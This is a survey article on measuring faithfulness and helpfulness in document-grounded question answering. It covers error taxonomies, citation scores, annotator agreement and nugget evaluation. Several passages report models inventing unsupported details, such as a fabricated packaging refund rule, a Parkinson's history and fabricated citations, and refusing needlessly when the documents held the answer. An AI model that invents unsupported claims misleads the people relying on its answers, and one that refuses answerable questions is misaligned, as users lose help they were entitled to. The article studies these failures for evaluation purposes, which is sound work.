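# Faithfulness and helpfulness in question answering from documents: how each is measured and when they conflict

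## What an answer drawn from documents should do, and how it fails

Grounded question answering is the task of answering a question from documents that the user supplies or a search system retrieves, and not only from a language model's memory (what training left in its parameters). Web search assistants do this, as do tools that let scientists ask questions about a set of papers and chat windows that explain a shop's or bank's policies. Engineers usually call the design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A model's memory goes out of date and doesn't include a firm's private records, whereas anyone can replace an old document with a new one and check an answer against it.

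An answer drawn from documents should assert only what the documents support, which researchers call faithfulness or groundedness, and it should meet the need of the person who asked, which is helpfulness. Many answers do both, but others do only one.

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline to resemble those now used in industry. Before any questions come in, software splits the documents into short passages, called chunks, and stores a numerical representation of each. A retriever then compares each incoming question with these representations and returns the closest passages. A second model reorders the passages by relevance and discards the least relevant. The language model receives the question with the remaining passages and writes an answer. Many products add citations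 so that readers can see which passage each statement is based on. GopherCite, the DeepMind system that Menick, Trebacz and colleagues describe in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), instead sends the question to Google Search and makes the model copy a word-for-word quotation from one of the resulting pages.

Half of the sixteen error types that Leung and colleagues list arise before the model starts writing, when the document is cut into chunks and the chunks are retrieved and reordered. In one of their examples, the question is about a platform that a travel company introduced in April 2019. The document was cut just after the sentence with the answer (an online booking platform), and the model received only the text that followed, so it replied that the platform was not specified. That reply is accurate for the passage the model received but wrong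 for the whole document. Most measures of faithfulness compare the answer with the retrieved passages, so a retrieval failure tends to show up as an unhelpful answer rather than an unfaithful one.

### Faithful, true and helpful answers

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. To measure it, researchers break an answer into single statements, or claims, that a person can check separately. They then ask whether the source entails each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the source is. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort claims into those the source entails, those it contradicts, and "baseless" claims, for which it contains no evidence either way. Much of the literature calls both contradicted and baseless claims hallucinations, a word that elsewhere also covers claims that are simply false.

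Their illustration is a subscription policy. New users get a 14-day free trial, must verify their identity before it starts, and may request one extension of seven days. A model's answer about this policy contains five claims:

- The trial lasts 14 days (entailed).
- Verified new users can extend it once by seven days (entailed, though a checker has to join up three sentences to see it).
- The policy applies to all users (contradicted).
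- Nobody needs verification (contradicted).
- The trial includes priority email support (baseless).

This answer scores two out of five if we count supported claims. Yu and colleagues also apply a stricter rule, which fails the whole answer if it contains one bad claim. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) are similarly strict in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, where they label every sentence and give the answer the worst of those labels. The choice of rule can make a headline figure several times higher or lower.

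Factuality is a separate property from faithfulness. An answer is factual if it is true of the world, whatever its sources contain. Menick and colleagues report a faithful answer that is false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and cited a page quoting the drink's slogan. Their human raters accepted the quotation as support. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) reports the opposite case. When a user asked where the band One Direction are from, GPT-3.5 answered London and added Mullingar, a town in Ireland. The addition is correct, but nothing in the supplied passage supports it, so it counts as unfaithful.

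The gap between the two properties can be wide. Menick and colleagues ran GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of the answers to be plausible replies supported by the quoted evidence. Raters who saw the answers without the evidence judged only 22.2% both truthful and informative. This was partly because a system that must quote a source has little to quote for some true answers. For example, hardly anyone has written a page stating that Red Bull does not cause wings to grow.

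Researchers disagree about whether a system should follow a source that is wrong. Yu and colleagues treat the retrieved text as the sole authority, because an auditor can then verify every claim by reading only the documents. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, want a model to weigh the supplied text against its own memory. They ask each question twice, once with a correct passage and once with an incorrect one, and average the two accuracies. The model's memory limits this score. A model that could answer 60% of the questions unaided can reach at most 80%, the average of 100% with correct passages and 60% with incorrect ones. Both the open and the commercial models they tested relied too heavily on the passage, whether it was right or wrong. The better approach surely depends on the document. A shop's returns policy is authoritative about returns to that shop,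 but a Reddit post, the source of some of Huang and colleagues' incorrect passages, can settle very few questions.

Recording both properties for every claim is a cleaner way to study the matter. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, gave models a short brief of figures about a neighbourhood and labelled each claim in their answers by origin (the brief or the model's memory) and by correctness. Each test also included a false premise that the brief refuted. Across sixteen model configurations, resistance to the false premise varied more with a model's family and generation than with its size, and was partly separate from skill at reading the brief.

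Helpfulness is how well an answer meets the asker's need. The answer has to be relevant, complete enough, clear and usable. Menick and colleagues captured part of this by asking raters whether an answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation. They asked separately whether the evidence was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. An answer can pass either test and fail the other. When asked why strawberries carry their seeds on the outside, for example, GopherCite replied that strawberries are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside. The quotation fully supports that claim, but the claim doesn't explain why.

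Perceived helpfulness is how helpful a reader judges an answer to be, usually without opening the sources. It can differ from actual helpfulness because readers notice fluency, length and confidence immediately but have to do some work to check accuracy. Menick and colleagues noticed that their raters' preferences between two answers often depended on structure rather than content. One rater said it was hard to choose when both answers seemed to contain the same information in different words.

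### The opened headphones

An invented example illustrates these terms together. A shop's policy reads: "Unopened items may be returned within 30 days. Opened items may be exchanged for the same model." A customer has opened a pair of headphones and asks for a refund. A system might give any of these four answers.

| Answer | Wording | Faithful to the policy? | Helpful to the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
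| Copied | "Unopened items may be returned within 30 days." | Yes, word for word | No. The headphones are open |
| Invented | "Yes, you can have a refund within 30 days if you kept the original packaging." | No | No, though it reads well |
| Refusal | "The documents do not cover this." | Only on a narrow reading | No. It hides the exchange |
| Exchange | "You can't get a refund on opened headphones, but you can exchange them for the same model." | Yes, or mostly, depending on the reader | Yes |

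The copied answer would pass any check of whether the policy supports it, but it might mislead a hurried customer into thinking that only the 30-day limit matters. The invented answer is worse, because it sends the customer back to the shop with a packaging rule that the staff have never heard of. Until then, it is probably the answer the customer would like best. The refusal is defensible if "this" means only refunds on opened goods, which the policy does not mention. But it leaves out an option available to a customer who wants to do something about a pair of headphones.

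Readers will also disagree about the exchange answer, because the word "refund" does not appear in the policy. A lenient reader infers that a shop which allows returns of unopened goods and exchanges of opened ones does not give money back for opened goods. A strict reader replies that the policy does not entail "no refund", since both sentences could be true of a shop that also refunds opened goods at the manager's discretion.

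Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) define terms for this sort of dispute in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. A sentence has explicit support if the document implies it and contains an equivalent of every event, relation or state in it. It has implicit support if the document implies it but lacks an equivalent of at least one of these. It is "Out-Dependent" if the document implies it only when combined with outside knowledge. In symbols, with D for the document, E for outside knowledge and s for the sentence, D ⊭ s but D ∪ E ⊨ s.

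"No refund" could fall under either of the last two. Ding and colleagues count ordinary knowledge of how people use language as part of every document. If the inference from "may be exchanged" to "no refund" depends only on understanding English, the support is implicit. If it depends on experience of how shops write their rules, the sentence is Out-Dependent. About 9% of the sentences in the summaries they labelled were Out-Dependent, so disputes like this one will not be rare. A cautious writer can avoid the dispute by writing, "For opened items the policy offers an exchange for the same model and does not mention a refund." Both readers accept that, but the answer is slightly less helpful because the customer has to draw the last conclusion alone.

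An answer can be faithful to a document and still be factually wrong. If the law in the shop's country entitles buyers to a refund on opened goods, the answer that they can only exchange them is false, even if it reflects the shop's policy accurately.

### Ways of being unfaithful

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known collection of errors in grounded answers. Annotators marked the faulty words in nearly 18,000 model outputs. The paper divides errors into conflicts with the source and baseless additions, and divides each of these into evident and subtle. An evident conflict is a wrong number or name that a reader can catch at a glance. A subtle conflict replaces a term with another with a different implication or severity. Subtle additions are inferences, sentiments or common assumptions that the source does not contain.

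Contradictions between an answer and its source are often small. In one RAGTruth example, the passages recommend 3D ultrasound scans between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and say the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks, but the answer gave 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a news report said that 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but a model wrote that 100 passengers and 5 crew did.

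Unsupported additions range from harmless to alarming. Leung and colleagues' system gave a hospital patient a history of Parkinson's disease that was not in the records. A more harmless example is a model writing that a restaurant takes credit cards when its source doesn't mention payment. The claim may well be true, but Niu and colleagues still count it as an error, because models often get such details wrong and the knowledge they store goes out of date. They also label it "implicit truth" so that more lenient users of the corpus can accept it. The packaging rule in the headphones answer is also an unsupported addition.

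Overgeneralising is harder to spot, because each word has some basis in the source. Yu and colleagues describe a text that discussed, with many conditions, whether a fraternity could sue a magazine for defamation. The model presented the conditions as settled fact and stated that the fraternity could not show financial harm, although the source mentioned only that someone would need to establish damages. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) found the same problem in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, when they put journalists' questions to three commercial tools. A senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers, an error they call attribution drift.

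Another error is to combine facts that do not belong together. Leung and colleagues asked for the sentences that two defendants received in separate judgments. The answer gave one defendant's prison term and then the other's right of appeal, as if the two were connected. In another case, the question was which of two companies had reduced its liabilities more. The model added two figures from the passages and reported a reduction of $50 million instead of $30 million. It still named the right company, so a grader who checked only the company's name would have missed the error.

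A citation can also fail to support its claim, even when the claim is right and the source is real. When a user asked on what day the pubs ran dry in a poem, GopherCite gave an exact date and quoted lines that describe the pubs running dry but contain no date. In scientific work, some citations are to references that do not exist. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) includes fabricated citations among twenty error patterns drawn up with practising scientists. Two standard scores measure how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

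The last kind of error occurs when the sources contain no answer and the model supplies one. Leung and colleagues asked for a company's total liabilities at the end of 2019, which their documents did not give. The model took a starting figure of $150 million, subtracted an acquisition, a financing round and an investment, added a restructuring, and arrived at $85 million. The arithmetic is correct, but total liabilities cannot be calculated this way. A less obvious version of the error is to treat missing information as evidence that something did not happen. When asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, which the documents did not cover, the model replied that it had raised no funds. This resembles the "no refund" inference about the headphones, except that the shop's policy does address opened goods and names a remedy for them.

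A model can also answer from memory when the source contains a different answer. One of Yu and colleagues' documents named a plaintiff as "Joe Doe", but the model wrote "John Doe".

### How often it happens

In RAGTruth's question-answering part, annotators found at least one error in 29.1% of 5,934 answers, and baseless additions far outnumbered conflicts. The questions were everyday ones, each with three short passages. All the answers came from 2023 models, and error rates varied widely between them. Of 989 answers from each model, 48 from GPT-4 contained an error (about 5%), compared with 510 from the small Llama-2-7B (about 52%). Hardly anyone now uses these models, so the error categories are more useful today than the percentages.

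Those figures were probably too low even for 2023. Yu and colleagues rechecked 2,675 of the corpus's original outputs, which included summaries and descriptions of businesses as well as answers to questions. A language model flagged the 1,546 outputs where its label differed from the original annotation, and two of the researchers then reviewed each one. They found 1.68 times as many faulty outputs as the first annotators had, including 676 in which no errors had been marked before. Of the 3,540 newly marked passages, 39% were unsupported generalisations, 25% were numerical or logical slips, 18% were inferences stated as fact and 8% were interference from the model's memory. Most of the errors that the first annotators missed therefore stayed close to the source. Yu and colleagues also report an earlier re-annotation of 408 outputs from the same corpus, which raised the count of faulty passages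 from 86 to 865. Annotators who find ten times as many errors in the same texts are presumably applying a stricter standard as well as reading more carefully, and these figures don't show how much of the increase comes from each.

Newer counts exist, but each has limitations. Hagar and colleagues tested ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM in July and August 2025, on 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok. Twelve of 40 answers contained at least one unsupported statement, including 10 of the 25 from ChatGPT and Gemini and two of the 15 from NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its responses. Most of the errors were confident interpretations that the documents didn't support, such as a description of a document's intended audience. Few were invented names or numbers. The sample is small and covers a single subject, and one person did all the annotation. Chen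 and colleagues report 35% in a much larger set of 3,224 answers, but to collect more errors they deliberately kept questions on which a model's answer had shared few words with the reference answer, so their figure reflects the difficulty of the test set rather than how often a product makes errors.

Ding and colleagues found that about 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's document summaries were unfaithful. This figure cannot be compared directly with Hagar and colleagues' 30%, because the two percentages use different units. The summaries average about five sentences. If each sentence independently had a 6% chance of being unfaithful, roughly a quarter of five-sentence summaries would contain at least one unfaithful sentence, which is close to Hagar and colleagues' figure. The two studies used different tasks, though, so the agreement may be luck.

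### Ways of being faithful and no use

An answer can avoid every error above and still fail the person who asked. The simplest failure is irrelevant copying, as in the first headphones answer. Leung and colleagues asked their system to summarise the facts of a defendant's crimes. It replied that the defendant had been found guilty of homicide and sentenced to life imprisonment. This was true and in the documents, but it left out that the defendant had tampered with a business partner's brakes. Benchmarks such as FACTS now screen out replies that are grounded in the documents but do not address the request.

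Vague answers are a similar failure. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the same system answered, "Due to its geographical location, climate, and topography." This answer is faithful, but it leaves out the useful fact that the country faces the part of the Pacific where 60% of the world's typhoons form. The retriever missed the passage containing that fact because the passage referred to the Philippines only as "the country".

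Omissions hurt an answer more when an expert judges it, because only an expert notices them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had scientists judge answers about their own papers. One question concerned the trial runs of an array of microphones before its deployment. The answer correctly reported that 8 of the 185 microphones had needed replacing. The scientist called it accurate but incomplete because it left out the main trial, from which most of the lessons about the array had come. The model's developer noticed that the same answer lacked detail, and the scientist also saw that it put the trials in the wrong order.

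The travel-company answer and the third answer about the headphones both fail by refusing needlessly. This failure is easy to overlook in an evaluation because a system that declines to answer makes no false claim. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* treats the ability to abstain as part of faithfulness, on the grounds that a faithful model should stay silent when the passages are irrelevant. That reasoning is sound, but it leaves open how to count a refusal when the passages contain the answer or part of it.

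Finally, an answer may report separate facts without combining them. Asked which of two defendants received the longer sentence, Leung and colleagues' system answered that one had received four years, that the context did not mention the other, and that the four-year sentence was therefore the longer. The other defendant had received eight years, but the system had ranked the passage containing this fact too low to use it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues list failures to synthesise across several papers among their error patterns. For a researcher this may be the most serious failure, since anyone can find the separate facts with an ordinary search. Synthesis can also merge facts wrongly, as when combining two judgments gave a muddled answer about the defendants, though combining three sentences gave the correct rule about extending the free trial.

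### Three ways the aims pull apart

A sentence copied from the source is faithful by construction, whereas paraphrasing it, applying it to the asker's case or explaining a term can introduce errors. Some simple automatic measures even reward copying. K-Precision, for example, is the proportion of an answer's words that appear in the source passage, so the copied headphones answer gets full marks. But readers often need the source rewritten. One document in Ding and colleagues' collection records that the golfer Jack Nicklaus was the youngest person to wear a green jacket and collected his sixth in 1986. A model wrote in its summary that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. The summary is far better than the original wording for a reader who does not follow golf, but it is also Out-Dependent, because nothing in the document connects the jacket with the tournament.

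A system that refuses questions to avoid bad answers also loses some good ones, because no system can tell perfectly which of its answers are bad. Menick and colleagues measured this trade-off in GopherCite. When it attempted every question in a set of short factual ones, raters judged 80% of its answers both plausible and supported. When it declined the third of questions on which its score was lowest, the figure for the rest rose to 90%. With 300 such questions, attempting all of them would yield 240 good answers and 60 bad ones, while attempting 200 would yield 180 good and 20 bad. Refusing would therefore avoid 40 bad answers but lose 60 good ones. On a second set, of questions that call for an explanation, declining a third raised the figure from 67% to 80%, which over 300 questions would avoid about 59 bad answers and lose about 41 good ones. Whether to refuse therefore depends on how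 hard the questions are and how much harm a bad answer does. Any figure for answer quality needs to be reported with coverage, the share of questions the system attempts.

Unlike the first two conflicts, the third would disappear if every reader checked every citation. A customer who has not seen the policy and compares the invented headphones answer with the exchange answer has good reason to prefer the one that begins with "yes". *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* notes that people like long, natural-sounding answers and that such answers help to build trust. It also cites earlier work in which a version of GPT-3 with retrieval gave replies that looked trustworthy but strayed from the passages. Niu and colleagues found more errors in longer responses. Hagar and colleagues say the errors they saw are harder to catch than a wrong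 name or date, because they sound plausible and fit what the reader already expects.

Developers often collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the answering model to score well on it. If the people choosing did not look at the sources, their choices contain no direct information about faithfulness for either model to learn from. Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite this way, but they showed raters the quotation beside each claim and asked whether it supported the claim before asking which answer they preferred.

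## Human annotation of support and usefulness

Researchers judge almost every automatic measure of faithfulness by how well it matches human labels, so errors in those labels carry over into the measures. Annotators have a fairly standard test for whether a source supports an answer, but they have several methods for judging whether the answer is useful, and each leaves out something a reader would care about.

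### The "according to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if a reader would accept it with the words "According to the source" in front. Much later work uses this test.

The annotator first reads the answer, the question and any earlier conversation, without the source, and decides whether everything in the answer is understandable. Suppose a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The reply "he was 25 years old" means little alone, but in context it means "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Linguists call this self-contained paraphrase an explicature. If the reply were "the band was The Beatles", no paraphrase would be clear, and the annotator would fail the answer and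 stop. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at this stage because annotators who can see it tend to be forgiving and mentally correct a badly worded answer.

The annotator then opens the source, puts "According to the source" before the paraphrase, and answers yes only if the source supports all of it. Misleading wording, missing context or one altered detail makes the answer no. The annotator may use some reasoning. For example, a page that gives Harrison's birth date and the album's release date supports the claim about his age, because the reader can subtract one date from the other.

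More formally, a sentence s in a context c is attributable to a source P if four conditions hold:

- The system supplied P along with s.
- The meaning of s in c is clear.
- The paraphrase of s is a statement that a reader can understand alone, knowing only the date.
- A generic reader would affirm "According to P, s", with the paraphrase in place of s, at "a chosen level of confidence".

The last condition lets each research team set its own standard. Researchers also can't consult a generic reader, so Rashkin and colleagues took the majority view of five annotators. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) used three annotators and required two yes votes.

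The copied headphones answer passes this test, and the invented one fails. The test is hard to apply to the refusal, because "The documents do not cover this" is a statement about the policy rather than one drawn from it. Annotators need a separate instruction for such replies.

The exchange answer is the difficult one to score. Rashkin and colleagues tell annotators to assume nothing beyond the text, so a strict annotator would reject the claim "no refund". They also ask for one verdict on the whole answer, so the exchange answer would get the same mark as the invented one, even though it is the most helpful. Scoring each claim separately would give it one out of two.

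Text that people write naturally often fails the test too. Rashkin and colleagues applied it to Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which people replied with help from Wikipedia. Only 15.6% of the human replies were fully attributable to the Wikipedia sentence supplied, compared with 92.4% of replies from a model trained to stay close to that sentence. Highlights that journalists wrote for their own news articles passed 54.1% of the time, compared with 99.4% for a system that copied sentences from the same articles.

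### Scoring citations

A search assistant's answer may contain a dozen sentences, each with several citations. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, an audit of four search assistants, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) used the "according to" test to define scores for such answers.

Annotators take the answer sentence by sentence and set aside anything that is not about the outside world, such as a question to the user. Every other sentence needs support, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. For each sentence, the annotator reads all the cited pages together and decides whether they fully support it. This gives the first score:

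Citation recall = fully supported statements ÷ statements that need support

A system could get high recall by citing every page on the web after every sentence, so annotators also label each citation as giving full, partial or no support. A citation counts if it fully supports the statement. A citation that gives partial support counts only if no single citation fully supports the statement but all of them together do. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one page cited for each benefit. Neither page is enough alone, but combining them is legitimate, so both citations count. If the sentence also cited a third page that covered both benefits, only that citation would count.

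Citation precision = (F + P) ÷ N

Here F is the number of citations that give full support, P is the number of partial ones that count under this rule, and N is the number of citations in the answer. The harmonic mean combines the two scores, and is high only when both are:

Citation F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer has three statements, with three, three and two citations. Each statement has one citation that fully supports it, and the other five citations are irrelevant or add only partial support. Recall is 3 ÷ 3, or 100%. Precision is 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%, and F1 is about 55%. Every statement is fully supported, but a reader who clicks on a citation at random will probably land on a page that doesn't fully support the statement.

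Two papers can report quite different citation scores for identical answers, depending on how they count partial support. The organisers of a large annual evaluation, described below, give half a point for any partial support. Suppose an answer has three sentences, the first with a partly supporting citation, the second with a fully supporting one and the third with none. With half points, precision is 75% and recall is 50%. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the same answer gets 50% and 33%, because the first sentence is not fully supported and so earns no credit.

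None of these scores depends on whether the answer addresses the question. The copied headphones answer gets 100% on all three if it cites the policy.

### How far annotators agree about support

Rashkin and colleagues employed and trained nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad. In a pilot, the annotators wrote a reason for every rating, and the researchers used these reasons to correct misunderstandings and revise the instructions. Afterward, two annotators rating the same conversational answer agreed 89% of the time on whether the source supported it. By the end, they needed 73 seconds for each answer, down from more than six minutes in the pilot. News summaries, which they had to compare with a whole article, still took over four minutes each.

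Annotators who trained together can agree with each other and still be wrong. Two of the researchers labelled 50 of the conversational answers, and the annotators matched them only 78% of the time. The researchers were usually stricter. One answer credited John Mayer with founding a charity, but the source gave the founder only as "mayer". The annotators accepted the answer, presumably because they knew who was meant, but the researchers rejected it.

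Raw agreement is also inflated when most labels are the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (p − e) ÷ (1 − e), where p is the share of items on which two annotators agree and e is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), for example, two annotators agreed on 94 of 100 claims. Each marked about four in five claims as supported, so they would agree on about 68% by chance, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.81.

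That is a good result, but the annotators were there to compare ordinary retrieval with a wiki that a model had compiled from the documents, and their labels did not settle which system's claims were better supported. One annotator found 78% of claims supported for both systems. The other found 78% supported for retrieval and 86% for the wiki. With 50 claims from each system, that gap is four claims and could easily be due to chance.

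A much larger study comes from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, an evaluation series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) covers answers from 45 systems to 36 questions taken from Bing's search logs. NIST's assessors made 10,907 judgements of whether the first passage cited for a sentence gave it full, partial or no support. Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but the budget did not cover assessing the rest. GPT-4o labelled the same pairs of sentences and passages, and the assessors saw its label before choosing their own for 14 of the 36 questions.

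Showing annotators a draft label saves effort but makes their judgments less independent. The assessors chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% of the time when they could see its label. The two sets of questions differed, which may explain some of the rise, but the assessors also seem to have accepted the model's label unless it was plainly wrong.

Thakur and colleagues had another person judge afresh 537 of the pairs on which the assessors and GPT-4o disagreed. On the pairs that assessors had labelled from scratch, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%, and chose the remaining label in the other cases. Some of the assessors' errors came from careless reading. One passage gave the ages of Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas as 19 and called their romance "perfectly age-appropriate", but an assessor gave "no support" to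 a sentence repeating this. Other errors probably came from relying on memory. An assessor gave "full support" to a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles after Conor Kennedy, although the passage never mentioned Styles. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same thing and overlooking the end of a long sentence.

We can roughly estimate the error rates from these figures if we assume that the new judge was always right, and that assessor and model were both right whenever they agreed. On those assumptions, the assessors mislabelled about 30% of the pairs they judged from scratch, and GPT-4o about 22%. The new judge was only one person and could also have made mistakes, so the true rates could be quite different. Still, a single human label on a long passage is weaker evidence than many evaluators assume.

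Human assessors and language models agree more closely on averages over many labels than on individual labels. Thakur and colleagues ranked the 45 systems by the assessors' labels and again by GPT-4o's, and the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was at least 0.79. A correlation of 0.79 means that about nine in ten pairs of systems appear in the same order in both rankings. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, report the same pattern with longer questions and a different model, GPT-OSS 120B. The human and model scores were close when averaged over a whole system but differed more on individual questions. Labels of this quality can show which of two systems cites better, but they are a poor basis for rejecting a particular answer.

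Annotators judge support more reliably when they have less to read. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people rated how well each of 70 medical claims was supported by a word-for-word quotation, using the same three levels of support. They agreed on 91% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.85. This is probably due in large part to the quotations being short, which makes it hard to overlook a sentence in the middle.

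Other recent studies differ on whether people or models are stricter. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), one annotator accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had flagged, apparently because the model was quicker to call a borderline claim overstated. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers judged whether claims from long AI-written reports were fully supported, and agreed with a model 69% of the time. When they disagreed, the researcher was stricter in 85% of cases. Many said the claims from one tool, Elicit, were confusing, and agreement rose to 75% when those claims were excluded. Rashkin and colleagues' first stage is meant to screen out such claims by having annotators reject anything they can't understand before checking for support.

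### Rating usefulness

Rereading the passage is slow, but it settles disagreements between annotators about support, except in borderline cases like "no refund". No text can settle disagreements about usefulness in the same way, because usefulness depends on who is asking. The copied headphones answer is useless to the customer who has opened the box, but it is the best of the four for a customer whose box is still sealed. Annotators are not the customers themselves, so they have to imagine who is asking when they judge usefulness.

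The quickest method is an agreement scale. Liu and colleagues showed annotators a question and an answer, and asked them to rate the claim "The response is a helpful and informative answer to the query" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The annotators did this before checking any citations, so the score measures perceived helpfulness. Annotating each answer took about four minutes, including the citation checks, and the usefulness rating was a small part of that time.

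*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what influences such ratings. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5, and another marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by models. Hosking and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the supplied material (their name for unfaithfulness) lowered it much less. On this evidence, raters would probably score the headphones refusal lower than the invented answer.

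In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made models write either assertively or cautiously, and compared the crowdworkers' error labels with their own on a subset of 300 texts. For the news summaries, the crowdworkers were also given the source article. Crowdworkers missed factual errors and inconsistencies in general, and missed more of them when the writing was assertive. In cautious texts they reported more factual errors than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their labels are not a neutral standard, but the result gives reason to doubt that asking raters directly about errors would fix the problem.

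Annotators' general impressions of an answer also affect their ratings of specific qualities. Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced an answer with one written for a different request. Crowdworkers rightly rated these answers as irrelevant. They also rated them as less factual, even though an answer can be true without being relevant.

A second common method is pairwise choice, in which the annotator sees two answers and picks the better one. Annotators don't have to decide what separates a rating of 3 from a 4, and the results are easy to use for ranking or training. Search Arena, a public site, collects such choices from users. However, a choice doesn't show why one answer won or whether both were bad. Experts in *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) therefore marked the faulty phrases in answers to 698 questions and explained what was wrong with each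 phrase.

People also agree less about preferences than about support. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of long reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, against 50% by chance, and kappa was 0.43. All three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Kappa was higher for law (0.50) than for daily life (0.37) or the arts (0.35), which would make sense if part of the disagreement is about taste.

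Specialists notice different things in an answer from other raters. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) paid experts in seven fields to choose between pairs of long answers and explain each choice in a paragraph. Each of the 260 judgements took 15 to 30 minutes. They then compared 50 of the explanations with 50 from crowdworkers who had rated WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that answers from web pages. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and crowdworkers in 20. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for experts and 6 times for crowdworkers. Crowdworkers were more likely to choose an answer for being short or specific, qualities that anyone can see. Both groups most often based their choice on how easy the answer was to follow. The two groups judged different questions, so the exact counts mean little,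 but a specialist can see gaps that others can't. For a question about why men go bald on top, one expert preferred the answer that gave two causes to the answer that gave one, and added that both had left out genetics.

Experts still disagreed. Kappa ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, and agreement couldn't be measured in three fields that had only one expert each. Xu and colleagues argue that such disagreement is not a mistake, since two experts can see the same strengths and weigh them differently. Their method is limited for grounded question answering because the experts judged accuracy from their own knowledge, with no sources to check against, and so measured factuality rather than faithfulness. Experts are also not typical of the people asking, since many of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

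### Checklists of facts

The remaining method uses a list of facts instead of an overall impression. For TREC's question-answering evaluation in 2003, assessors wrote down the facts a good answer should contain, which they called nuggets, and then checked each answer for them. A "vital" nugget must be in any good answer, whereas an "okay" one is worth having but not essential. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, revived the method for the same 2024 evaluation that Thakur and colleagues studied. For a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, for example, the fact that they sold slaves to European traders is a vital nugget, and the fact that their actions did lasting harm to Africa is an okay one.

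The assessor marks each nugget as supported by the answer, partly supported or absent. The main score gives no credit for partial matches:

Strict vital score = vital nuggets fully present in the answer ÷ vital nuggets on the list

A second version counts both vital and okay nuggets. For the customer with the opened headphones, the list might have one vital nugget (opened items can be exchanged for the same model) and one okay nugget (unopened items can be returned within 30 days). The exchange answer scores 1 out of 1 on vital nuggets. The other three score 0, although the copied answer contains the okay nugget. Of all these methods, scoring on vital nuggets separates the four answers most clearly.

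Human annotation is also slow. NIST's assessors needed about two and a half hours to write a list of around 14 nuggets for one question. Editing a model's draft took about an hour, and someone still had to compare every answer with the list. Pradeep and colleagues had GPT-4o make this comparison, and it was stricter than the assessors. Using the lists that assessors had edited, it found 27% of the nuggets in the answers, while the assessors found 36%. In Upadhyay and colleagues' results a year later, GPT-4.1 was more lenient than the assessors on the five systems they scored highest, giving them strict vital scores between 0.42 and 0.50, compared with the assessors' 0.31 to 0.39.

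A nugget score measures only which of the expected facts an answer includes. Suppose a system told the customer about the exchange and then added that a refund was also possible with the original packaging. The answer would get full marks because it includes the vital nugget, and only a separate check of support would catch the invented refund. Clarity doesn't affect the score either, nor does padding within TREC's 400-word limit.

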